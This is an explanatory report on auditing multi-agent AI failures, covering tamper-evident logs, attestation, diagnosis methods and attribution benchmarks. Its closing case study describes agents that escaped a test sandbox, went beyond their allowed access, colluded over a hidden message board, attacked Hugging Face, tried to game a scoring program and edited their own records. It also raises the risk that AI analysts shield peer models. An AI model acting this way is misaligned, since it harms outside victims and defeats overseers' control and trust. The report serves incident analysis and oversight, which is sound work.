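The copy held elsewhere is essential, because without it the owner can replace the speed and all the fingerprints, and the edited log will still be consistent. Fingerprints also need to be sent out often, because a vehicle that sends one once a minute gives its owner up to a minute to rewrite the latest entries.

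A determined forger could defeat the simple function by also changing the third speed to 88, which would make the final fingerprint 34 again. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose fingerprints can have up to 78 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same fingerprint.

A hash chain cannot detect an entry that was false from the start. If the speed sensor reads 9 when the vehicle is travelling at 14, the vehicle calculates the fingerprints 55, 71 and 46 and sends out 46, and every later check will succeed. The same is true if the software was written to record 9 falsely. To expose the false entry, an investigator needs a second source, such as another robot that measured the vehicle's speed as it passed. The swarm robots of O'Keeffe and colleagues relied on the same kind of comparison.

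### Checking a log by running it again

PeerReview, which Andreas Haeberlen, Petr Kouznetsov and Peter Druschel presented in 2007, uses such logs to find faulty machines in a network. Each machine records every message it sends and receives in a hash chain, and attaches a signed fingerprint of its log to the messages it sends. Other machines, acting as its witnesses, collect these fingerprints from the recipients, request its log, and check that the two agree. If a machine keeps different logs for different partners, the witnesses will detect it because the signed fingerprints won't fit into a single chain.

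The witnesses then feed the recorded inputs into their own copy of the program the machine should be running. If the copy's outputs differ from the recorded ones, the machine has not followed its program, and anyone can verify this by repeating the check with the signed log.

A witness can also run a copy of a program that has a memory, which the observer in Millard and colleagues' experiment couldn't do. The witness has the complete log, so it can reproduce the memory by starting the copy from the beginning. PeerReview also doesn't need the limit on the total number of faults that Preparata and colleagues assumed. One correct witness for each machine is enough, because an accusation comes with evidence that others can verify, so faulty witnesses can't convict a healthy machine.

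The witnesses need the program and every message, which competing companies are unlikely to share. Each witness also has to repeat the machine's work, and its copy of the program must produce exactly the same outputs from the same inputs. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the log would have to include the random numbers. Even then, small rounding differences between processors can change a word.

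PeerReview also can't check inputs from outside the network. If a route agent loads an outdated toll list and follows its program correctly, the witnesses will get the same route over the bridge and find no fault.

### Hardware attestation

A log contains what a program wrote, but the checker may not know which program wrote it. Hardware attestation addresses this with a chip that holds a secret signing key from its manufacturer. It works in four steps:

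1. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software that the machine loads.
2. The checker sends the machine a random number.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number together.
4. The checker verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public information and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expected.

The random number prevents the machine from reusing an old reply. If the check succeeds, the checker knows that a genuine chip reported loading that exact software, provided nobody has broken into the chip.

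After an audit, the auditor can publish the model's fingerprint so that customers can check that the company is still running the same model and has not replaced it with a cheaper one. But the check doesn't show that the model behaves as it did during the audit, because a model that recognises tests could behave differently during them and still have the same fingerprint.

Attestation has a fairly small effect on speed. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) measured how much a language model slows down when the processor runs in a protected mode that supports attestation. The slowdown was less than 7 per cent for most typical requests and close to zero for large models with long texts. Attestation also requires the machine's owner to have suitable chips and the checker to trust the chips' manufacturer.

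The protection is weaker against somebody who can open the machine. In 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract signing keys from protected systems based on Intel and AMD processors, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. An attacker with such a key can sign false statements about which software is running. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the owner has, and the checker may have reason to distrust the owner.

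### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof, which relies on mathematics rather than a trusted chip, lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A neural network's developer first publishes a fingerprint of the weights. The developer can then prove that each output came from running the network with those weights on a given input. The checker can verify this without seeing the weights, so the developer doesn't have to reveal trade secrets.

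Generating the proof is slow. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that their system could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in just under 15 minutes, while the run itself takes seconds at most. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes, so it was easy to send. Later systems may well be faster, but on these figures a developer could prove an occasional disputed answer but not every answer of a busy service. For a robot arm that has to act several times a second, the proofs would have to be generated after it acts.

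A proof of correct computation does not show that the computation was the right one to run. The route agent could prove that it ran its published program on the planner's request and an old list of toll roads, and the route would still cross the toll bridge. Similarly, a controller that learned in training to close the gripper early will miss the bowl even when it runs flawlessly.

The proof does help locate the fault. If the planner knows that the agent ran the expected program on the expected request, it can rule out a substituted program and a request altered on the way. The fault must then be in the program, its data or the original request. But checking the route against a map would catch the problem with the bridge, and would take far less work than a proof of how the agent arrived at the route.

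### When one agent vouches for another

An agent often can't check the machine that did the work, because it dealt only with an intermediary. Suppose agent A asks B for a report, and B passes part of the job to C. C signs its result, B checks it, and B sends A a signed statement that the result is sound. A can verify B's signature, which proves that B made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that C's work is good or that B checked it carefully.

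The statement's reliability depends on B's checks. If C gets 10 of every 100 jobs wrong and B catches 8 of them, B will vouch for 92 jobs, of which 2 are wrong, so about 2 per cent of the work A receives is faulty. If B signs everything without checking, 10 per cent is faulty, and A sees the same signatures. Tomašev and colleagues warn that in long chains each agent may pass requests on without questioning them, so that small misunderstandings spread.

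B can make its statement more useful by forwarding C's own attestation, which A can check without relying on B's judgement. But A must then know which program C should have been running, and B may not want to reveal its supplier. Without that attestation, A could measure B's checks directly if C cooperates, by planting known errors in some of the work C sends to B and counting how many B vouches for. This wastes some work, and it tests B only on the kinds of error A thought to plant.

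All of this assumes that A knows whose key was used. A signature shows that somebody with a particular key signed a statement, but a separate, trusted register is needed to connect that key to a company. Reid and colleagues list identity standards for agents among the missing infrastructure that controls depend on. Without such a register, B could invent C, sign as C and then vouch for the result.

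## Finding which system failed in a chain of closed systems

A delivery company's booking agent asks a route agent, A, for a toll-free drive to the airport. A gets its list of toll roads from a data agent, B. A pricing agent, C, uses the same list to price the route. The route crosses a toll bridge, C quotes no toll, and the driver has to pay one. The company can detect the failure from the receipt. But other firms run the three agents and the company can't see inside them, so it has to work out which one failed from the messages passed between them.

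### Suspects from contradictions

The standard logic for this problem comes from *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987). The investigator needs a description of how the parts connect and what each does when it works correctly, plus an observation that contradicts that description. The investigator does not have to open a part or list the ways it can fail.

Each contradiction identifies a set of parts that can't all be healthy, which Reiter calls a conflict set. If A and B were both healthy, the route would avoid the bridge, so at least one of them is faulty. If B and C were both healthy, the quote would include the toll, so at least one of them is faulty.

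A diagnosis, written Δ, must include at least one suspect from every conflict set S:

$$\Delta \cap S \neq \varnothing \quad \text{for every } S.$$

A diagnosis must also contain no unnecessary parts. The sets {A, B} and {B, C} therefore allow two diagnoses: B alone, or A and C together. Blaming A and B would also cover both sets, but A is unnecessary because B is in both. Without this rule, the company could always explain a failure by declaring everything faulty. Preparata and colleagues avoided that problem by limiting the number of faults.

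The logic alone does not show which of the two diagnoses is more likely. If each agent fails independently on 1 per cent of jobs, a fault in B alone is 99 times as likely as faults in A and C but not B. If A and C run on the same language model, they may make the same mistakes, which could make the ratio much smaller.

One more observation at a boundary will show which system failed. The company needs only a copy of the list that B sent, and some assurance that B sent the same one to A and C. If the bridge is missing from the list, B is faulty, which explains both the route and the quote. If the bridge is on the list, A and C each received correct data and mishandled it.

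Reiter's example is an adding circuit of five logic gates in which both outputs are wrong. Either the gate that feeds both outputs is faulty, or a second gate is faulty along with one of two others. Measuring the wire leaving the shared gate shows whether that gate is faulty. If it isn't, one more measurement is enough to tell which of the two remaining pairs is faulty.

Testing every combination of parts quickly becomes impractical, since 20 parts have more than a million combinations. Reiter therefore gave an algorithm that builds diagnoses from the conflict sets. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson (1989) showed that the algorithm could miss diagnoses and published a corrected version. Reiter aimed his approach mainly at static systems. *A More General Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (2023) extends it to others, such as the discrete-event systems that Sampath and colleagues studied.

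### Checking a chain at its midpoint

If the systems form a simple chain, an investigator can find a single fault with few checks. Suppose eight systems each work on the output of the one before, and the last output is wrong. The investigator first checks the fourth system's output. If it is wrong, the fault is in the first four systems, and otherwise it is in the last four. Each further check halves the remaining group in the same way, so three checks in total identify the faulty system. A chain of 1,000 systems would need at most ten.

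This works only if somebody recorded the output at each boundary. If systems three to six belong to a company that shares only its final result, the investigator can trace a fault to that company but can't tell which of its four systems needs repair.

The investigator must also be able to tell a good output from a bad one. If each of three verdicts is right 80 per cent of the time, all three will be right only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Some intermediate outputs, such as a research plan, are hard to judge before the work is finished.

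Finally, the search assumes one fault whose effects persist down the chain. Suppose system two makes a mistake, system five corrects it, and system seven makes a new one. The output at the midpoint is wrong, so the search moves to the first half and ends at system two, whose mistake was corrected, instead of system seven.

### Diagnosing robots from their messages

Many robots run dozens of programs that exchange messages over named channels. In the Robot Operating System (ROS), a common framework for such programs, engineers can apply Reiter's logic to these messages without altering the programs. Small programs called observers check whether messages arrive at the expected rate, whether their timestamps are recent, and whether two sensors agree about how the robot is moving. Other observers check whether a program is running and how much processor time it uses. A diagnosis program then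 applies the rule that if a program's output is faulty, either the program or one of its inputs is faulty.

Suppose a laser scanner's driver sends scans to two programs, one that estimates the robot's position and one that maps obstacles. If the position and the map both arrive late, the fault could be in the driver alone or in both programs. An observer on the scan channel can check whether the scans are late too. If they are, the driver is the simplest explanation, and if they are on time, the two programs are more likely to be at fault.

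Even then the diagnosis could be wrong, because an overloaded processor might be slowing both programs. The diagnosis program can consider that cause only if an engineer included it in the model. Most of the observers also check timing rather than content, so they may miss a scanner that sends wrong distances on time. But a rough diagnosis is often enough for a safe response, such as stopping the robot as soon as its scanner fails.

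A fault in one robot can also affect others. In a formation, each follower steers partly by measurements it receives from the robots ahead. If the second robot in a line loses power in one motor, it slows down, and the third slows down to keep its distance. Both robots are now moving at abnormal speeds, although only the second is faulty.

Daigle, Koutsoukos and Biswas (2007), in *Distributed Diagnosis in Formations of Mobile Robots*, used the order of events to tell such cases apart. They calculated from a physical model which measurements each fault would disturb first, and whether these would rise or fall. In the line of robots, the second robot's speed drops before the third's. Each robot carries its own diagnoser and receives enough measurements to identify the fault correctly without consulting the others, so the robots don't have to send all their measurements to a central computer.

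The method was tested on four robots. It assumes that only one fault occurs at a time and that the fault appears suddenly and persists, so it does not cover gradual wear or occasional wheel slip. The robots are only partly closed to one another, because they share measurements and the designers had a model of their mechanics.

### Failed teams of language-model agents

Nobody can write an exact model of how a healthy language-model agent behaves, because two good research agents might search for different things and both succeed. Investigators therefore usually use another language model to read the log of a failed run and identify the agent and the step at fault.

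Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created the Who&When benchmark to test this. It contains 184 failure logs from 127 teams of agents that were trying to answer practical questions, for example by searching the web. A program assembled most of the teams, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and have up to 130 steps.

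Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. A step is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualified, the experts marked the earliest one. They spent 84 hours on this and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own annotations.

The investigator was GPT-4o, now an old model. It named the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time when it read the whole log at once. It was better at finding the faulty step when it read one step at a time, but succeeded in only 14.2 per cent of cases. On the longest logs, its accuracy at finding the step was close to zero. It did better when its answers were combined over many failures, correctly identifying which Magentic-One agent caused the most failures. A developer can use that result to decide what to improve first, even if many of the individual answers are wrong.

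Results have improved a great deal since then. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026), a language model first turns the log into a graph that links each action to the earlier work it reused. A second model then starts from a suspicious action and follows the links backwards. It moves the blame to an earlier action only if it can confirm from the original log that the error came from there. The table compares results obtained without access to the correct answer to the original question.

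| Investigator | Short logs: right agent | Short logs: right step | Magentic-One: right agent | Magentic-One: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, whole log | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 5, whole log | 67% | 46% | 50% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5, graph | 71% | 55% | 64% | 29% |

Most of the improvement in finding the step came from the newer model. The layout of the log mattered more for older models. Grouping consecutive steps by the same agent raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 21 to 48 per cent on the short logs. Bakish and colleagues report that their method came within three steps of the right one in 84 per cent of the short logs, but this is a loose test, because a window of seven steps can cover most of a ten-step log.

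In *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that their system, DuoTrace, correctly named the agent at fault 72.3 per cent of the time and the step 50.0 per cent of the time over the whole benchmark. DuoTrace learns what successful runs look like and picks out the most unusual fifth of the steps in a failed one. A language model then judges only these steps and their immediate neighbours in the chain of calls. Naming the step remains harder than naming the agent, and *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found the same for every method it compared.

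A link between two steps shows where information came from, but not whether the receiving agent used it properly. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a program correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake ends up in the final answer. Only the second step is at fault, although the answer depends on both.

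BLADE therefore examines individual handovers and classifies how the receiving agent used the information it was given, for example whether it misread it, passed on an existing error or repaired one. Guo and colleagues tested BLADE on 1,228 failed runs. Links alone gave mixed results, but adding the handover checks improved accuracy at finding the faulty step by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on all four sets of runs where they tested this separately. On three of the sets, checking selected handovers worked at least as well as checking every possible one, with 13 to 23 per cent as many checks.

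### What a fuller log adds

The logs in the Who&When benchmark contain what each agent produced, but not the full instructions and context it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that developers can't reliably find the cause of at least 21 per cent of the benchmark's failures from such logs. They recorded 220 new failures in full, then removed parts of the record to see how much less accurately a language model diagnosed them. The model could search the log and had the correct answer to the original task.

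| What the log contains | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No system design or agent settings | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Losing the inputs hurt diagnosis the most. An investigator who has only the outputs knows what each agent produced and in what order, but not what information it had. In the toll example, the investigator would see that A chose the bridge, but not whether the bridge was on A's list. A company investigating a failure that involves its partners' agents probably has full logs of its own agents but only the outputs of its partners', which puts it between the top and bottom rows.

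Chen and colleagues' results are compatible with those for DuoTrace, even though DuoTrace did better by discarding most of the log. It makes sense to record as much as possible, because nobody knows in advance which details will matter, and then give the investigating model only the relevant parts.

Even with the full log, the investigator picked the wrong step seven times in ten. Early mistakes were especially hard to find, probably because a bad plan may do no visible harm until much later. In Magentic-One, the investigator found 52 per cent of mistakes made in the last third of a run, but 8 per cent of those made in the first third.

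Repeatedly halving the log also did badly, finding the right step in 12.9 per cent of cases, compared with 28.1 per cent for reading the whole log. A log of 30 steps takes about five halvings, so 12.9 per cent is roughly what we would expect if each decision were right two times in three. The model had to guess which half contained the mistake, which is harder than checking whether the output at the midpoint is correct.

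Changing a suspected step and rerunning the system from there improved accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent. A company can do this with its own agents, but with a partner's agent only if the partner cooperates. Otherwise, it can often substitute another agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends changing the agent, its surrounding software or its environment one at a time to see whether the failure persists, and ruling out a faulty test before blaming any agent. In the toll example, the company could send B's list to a different route agent. If that agent also chose the bridge, the list would become the most likely cause.

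### Which mistake counts as the cause

Two investigators can agree about everything that happened and still blame different agents for the failure. Suppose agent B sends an outdated list, and agent A doesn't check it against an official register as it should. Under the Who&When rule, the cause is B's mistake, because it came first and correcting it would have prevented the failure. Chen and colleagues instead look for the point at which failure became inevitable, which here is A's missed check, because the error was recoverable until then.

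An engineer would want to fix both. Companies that plan to rely on such verdicts should agree beforehand on what each agent must check. Otherwise, each company can choose the rule that blames the other. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) questions whether a failure has a single decisive step, and its benchmark allows several attributions, each with its reasons.

Human experts also disagree. In Chen and colleagues' first round of annotation, agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect. An automated investigator's answer may therefore be defensible even if it differs from the final label.

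### What to record at each handover

Agents that work together through the Agent2Agent protocol don't have to reveal how they produced a result, but the companies that run them can still record what the agents send each other. The table lists what each side should store when one agent hands work to another.

| Record | In the toll example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent and version acted, and which company runs it | Whether a recent update caused the change |
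| Instruction | The request for a toll-free drive, exactly as A received it | Whether the words about tolls were lost before they reached A |
| Authority | On whose behalf A acts, and whether it may also book and pay | Whether A was allowed to do what it did |
| Input | The list of toll roads that B supplied | Whether A misused good data or relied on bad data |
| Output | The route that A returned | Whether the error already existed when A finished |
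| Shared trace number | One number on every record that belongs to this trip | Which records to compare |

Both sides need to store the message passed between them so that their records can be compared. If the booking agent's record includes the words "avoid tolls" and A's does not, either something changed the message on the way or one of the records is false. A hash chain would make later edits to the records detectable.

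The other records are of little use without the shared trace number. If A handles 10,000 requests a day and numbers them in its own way, the delivery company may be unable to show which of A's records belongs to its trip. Every agent in the chain has to pass on the same number, including agents the original customer never deals with.

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that a trace can record each use of a tool without recording which version of the policy allowed it. They examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Monitoring traces were clearly visible in 37, but only six made clear where somebody could stop an action before it took effect. These figures reflect only what outsiders can find out, because companies may have controls that they don't describe in public.

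Recording everything would be expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose agents check new customers. It would be impractical for the bank to store and process every model call, reasoning step and exchange between agents, and much of the data would sit with other companies that don't share it. Srikumar and Nguyen suggest logging the riskiest uses most closely and agreeing on a common format for recording which model ran, which tools it used and what data it read. Handover records are a sensible minimum, because they are much smaller than full internal logs and contain the inputs that Chen and colleagues found so valuable.

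Sometimes no log survives and the investigator has only the finished text. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes building traceability into the text as the agents generate it, so that an investigator can later tell which agent wrote each part. This would identify the agent that wrote a wrong sentence, but that agent may have faithfully repeated an error it received.

### When every agent followed its rules

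In some failures, no single agent is at fault. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between organisations' agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can reach. In such cases, investigators may be able to read every log and still not understand the joint decision.

Suppose a shop's purchasing agent raises its order by 20 per cent whenever a supplier quotes a longer delivery time. The supplier's agent adds a day to its quote whenever an order is larger than the previous one. Before a holiday, the shop raises its usual order from 100 boxes to 120. The supplier's agent quotes a longer delivery time after each order, so the next orders are for 144, 173 and 207 boxes. The shop soon has twice as much stock as it needs.

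According to the logs, the shop's agent responded sensibly to slower deliveries and the supplier's agent responded sensibly to rising demand. Reiter's method finds no fault in either agent, because both behaved exactly as described. The Who&When test doesn't help much either, because correcting either an order or a quote could have stopped the spiral, so the test would attribute the failure to whichever came first.

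An investigator could see the spiral by putting both companies' records in one sequence. To confirm the cause, the investigator would have to run the two agents together and change one rule at a time. The companies could run the same test before they connect their agents, using copies that keep their internals hidden. The test would have to run for several rounds because a single order and quote would look normal.

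## Investigating an incident and deciding who answers for it

Two companies can compare their records only if they know they are investigating the same incident. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. The intruder was a large group of OpenAI's agents that had escaped from a test environment. The two companies did not connect the intrusion to the escape until a week after the attack ended.

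The agents were taking ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether an AI model can exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but they got around both restrictions through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. Most dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August 2026.

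| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they allow to continue |
| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of Artifactory, and take it offline |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
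| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| July 19 | A new alert makes OpenAI investigate its agents |
| July 20 | Matching passwords and access keys connect the two investigations |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all use of the research model behind most of the attack |
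| July 29 | Outside investigators arrive at OpenAI |

### What the victim could reconstruct

Hugging Face detected the attack from its own security alerts, which it sorts with a language model. Several related alerts pointed to a break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents then analysed a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Within hours, the company could reconstruct the sequence of events, list the passwords and access keys involved, and separate real damage from decoys. It also found and closed the weaknesses that had let the attacker in.

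The company could not identify the attacker. It described an autonomous system, apparently built on a security research tool, but didn't know which language model the system used. Somebody might have run an openly available model or tricked a commercial one into ignoring its safeguards.

Hugging Face could not tell how many agents had attacked it. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a longer account from the company, which attributes about 17,600 actions to one agent. Investigators with access to OpenAI's records later counted about 700 agents. The actions had come through many short-lived sandboxes (isolated environments for running code), so Hugging Face probably had little evidence of where one agent's work ended and another's began.

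Even this partial view depended on records the attacker had left behind. According to an extract skybrian quotes in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company reconstructed the actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox. Without access to those logs, the company would have known much less.

Hugging Face was only partly right about the motive when it concluded that the agent wanted to steal the solutions to its test. One of its employees, Adrien Carreira, told Fortune (2026) that the agent had behaved somewhat cautiously and hadn't been trying to break things. The outside investigators, who could read the agents' messages and reasoning, agreed that the agents were trying to cheat, but concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, which would mean there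 were no solutions to steal.

The two motives call for different precautions. Storing the answers more securely would make them harder to steal, but it would not stop agents trying to fool the scoring program. Removing impossible tasks would probably have done more to prevent this attack.

### What OpenAI could add

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. Three days later, while investigating its own agents, it found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored on an outside service. It asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled two during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment when OpenAI discovered that it was responsible.

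The two access keys served as a shared trace number because they appeared in both companies' records. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the agents' account on the outside service. A server name alone is weaker evidence because an attacker can send traffic through someone else's machine, as these agents did with a sandbox belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal.

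OpenAI could then identify the models. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. OpenAI also had the instructions, which told each agent to use only one specified weakness to complete its task.

The company's records helped explain why so many agents ignored those instructions. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to join the message board when OpenAI allowed them to reason more.

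OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. In one exercise, an agent had to rebuild a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original instead and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also reviewed the reasoning traces from a training run that contributed to the research model and found that unauthorised messages between agents had stayed about as common but become more serious.

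This explanation is plausible, and nobody without access to the training records could have produced it. It comes entirely from the company that did the training. The outside investigators did not check it because the agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour had arisen.

### Warnings that did not stop the test

OpenAI had detected much of the problem before the attack. On June 27, its staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of the server. It took the server offline, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted the tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed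 to act on them.

Detection and localisation had therefore worked fairly well, at least for the earlier activity. Oversight failed because people with the power to stop the tests either didn't use it or didn't know enough to use it. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or realise how much the communication between agents mattered.

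OpenAI has since claimed that its current system for monitoring reasoning traces would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that the system wasn't running on these agents, so the incident doesn't show that monitoring fails. But OpenAI's claim is hard to assess without knowing how many false alarms the system would have raised among the tens of thousands of other agents in the tests. Staff had received an alert on June 27 and let the run continue, so another alert might not have stopped the attack.

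### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited Redwood Research and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They interviewed nine of its researchers but had to ask the company for data instead of searching its systems themselves.

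The agreement set seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the test had contributed to the incident. OpenAI added the last question. It also set the period under investigation, from June 26 to July 13.

The investigators used a copy of the main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Together, these let them trace a message to the agent that wrote it, then read that agent's reasoning at the time.

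They first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the attack. A sample like this can't show how many agents used the message board without joining the attack, since most of its transcripts come from agents that joined. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the board.

To check how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board. If that figure comes directly from the sample, it could be off by about six percentage points either way. For the remaining messages, the investigators usually had the text but not the reasoning behind it. The agents had altered entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. The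 investigators found only small alterations but could not rule out having missed larger ones.

About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined. The reasoning in their transcripts showed that they recognised the attack as outside their task. They took part because it might help all of them cheat, and because they had a general tendency to help other agents. This rules out a simple misunderstanding of the instructions, which Hugging Face could not have ruled out from its logs.

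The investigators could also see how work spread through the group. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and many recipients passed on parts of their assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from this agent, either directly or through others. But several other agents also coordinated the attack, so the evidence doesn't show that removing any one agent would have prevented it.

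### Why the investigators needed AI analysts

Nobody could have read all the evidence in six days. Many transcripts contained millions of tokens. If the average was three million, or about 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours for one transcript. All 1,300 would take 195,000 hours, or nearly a century of full-time work. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face making a similar point about its own logs, that AI attackers increase the amount of evidence defenders must interpret.

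Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents often directed other agents, and together they wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators could check only part of it by hand, because a message or a line of reasoning often made little sense without its context.

The analysts made serious mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for altered transcripts missed several, including one from the agent that had founded the message board. Results could also depend heavily on definitions. The share of agents that showed an interest in altering their own records was at least 20 per cent under a narrow definition and around 50 per cent under looser ones.

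Errors of judgement were harder to correct. The analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen access keys to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it a harmless-looking description. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested the first might have exaggerated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the change.

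The investigators also had to consider whether the analysts were lying. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that had carried out the attack, and its agents had knowingly worked with others on forbidden activity. Reading about that cooperation might have made the analysts more likely to cover for the agents they were studying. The investigators found no case of lying but weren't confident they would have detected one.

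Research on AI judges found that a model judging its own copies may share their errors, and in this investigation the analysts and some of the suspects were the same model. Using another developer's model as an analyst could have provided a useful comparison. OpenAI might not have wanted to send confidential transcripts to a competitor, but it could have let the investigators run an openly available model on its own computers.

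Hugging Face first tried commercial models for its investigation, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen access keys to an outside provider. OpenAI's investigators encountered the same kind of safeguard, but OpenAI could switch it off for them. An outside investigator without the developer's help should therefore have a suitable model ready before an incident.

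Investigators can test AI analysts with questions whose answers they already know. When Wijk and colleagues estimated the time of each action, they checked their method this way against 20 exact times that OpenAI had retrieved. They could also have planted a few invented deceptions in copies of the transcripts, as investigators can with a panel of AI judges, and counted how many the analysts reported.

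### The terms of access

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited the outside review to a set period, which excluded the message boards that agents had used during training in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The review agreement also excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its internal investigation. The outside report therefore covers much of what the agents did but gives readers little basis for judging whether OpenAI should have stopped them.

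OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the agreement. The investigators quoted more than a hundred passages of the agents' reasoning in a private version, but OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations in the public one. It removed details of how it trained and used the research model.

Wijk and colleagues opened the report by stating that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the omissions they point out. This is a useful safeguard because readers know whether the investigators believe something important is missing, although they still have to trust that judgement.

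The investigators took no payment, but they accepted about $400,000 worth of computing credits for the analysis. They also admit that some decisions about the wording and the removed passages were affected by their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They still stand by their conclusions, and they praise OpenAI for sharing so much data during a live investigation. Their defence is reasonable, since there would have been no outside investigation without the invitation. But investigators who depend on being invited back have a reason to be polite, and readers can't tell how much that affected the report.

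Henry makes a different criticism, that nobody seems to have examined the research model's activations. The investigators could not even question the model, which OpenAI said it had shut down, encrypted and closed to its own researchers after the incident. Henry accepts that the failure to examine activations wasn't purely a choice, because Google DeepMind's interpretability team has found that most current techniques work poorly on long, complex tasks like these.

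Henry also objects that the investigators relied on text written by agents that were trying to edit their own records. That concern applies more to the record of actions than to the reasoning. The investigators found that the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, which often openly described their plans to cheat. Activations would have been most useful for checking whether that reasoning left anything out.

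Before the investigation, METR published a list of questions that an inquiry into this kind of incident should answer. The agreement with OpenAI left out three of them. The table shows these questions and the access each would probably require.

| Question left out | Access it would probably require |
|---|---|
| Was the behaviour part of a broader pattern? | Transcripts from other tests and from training |
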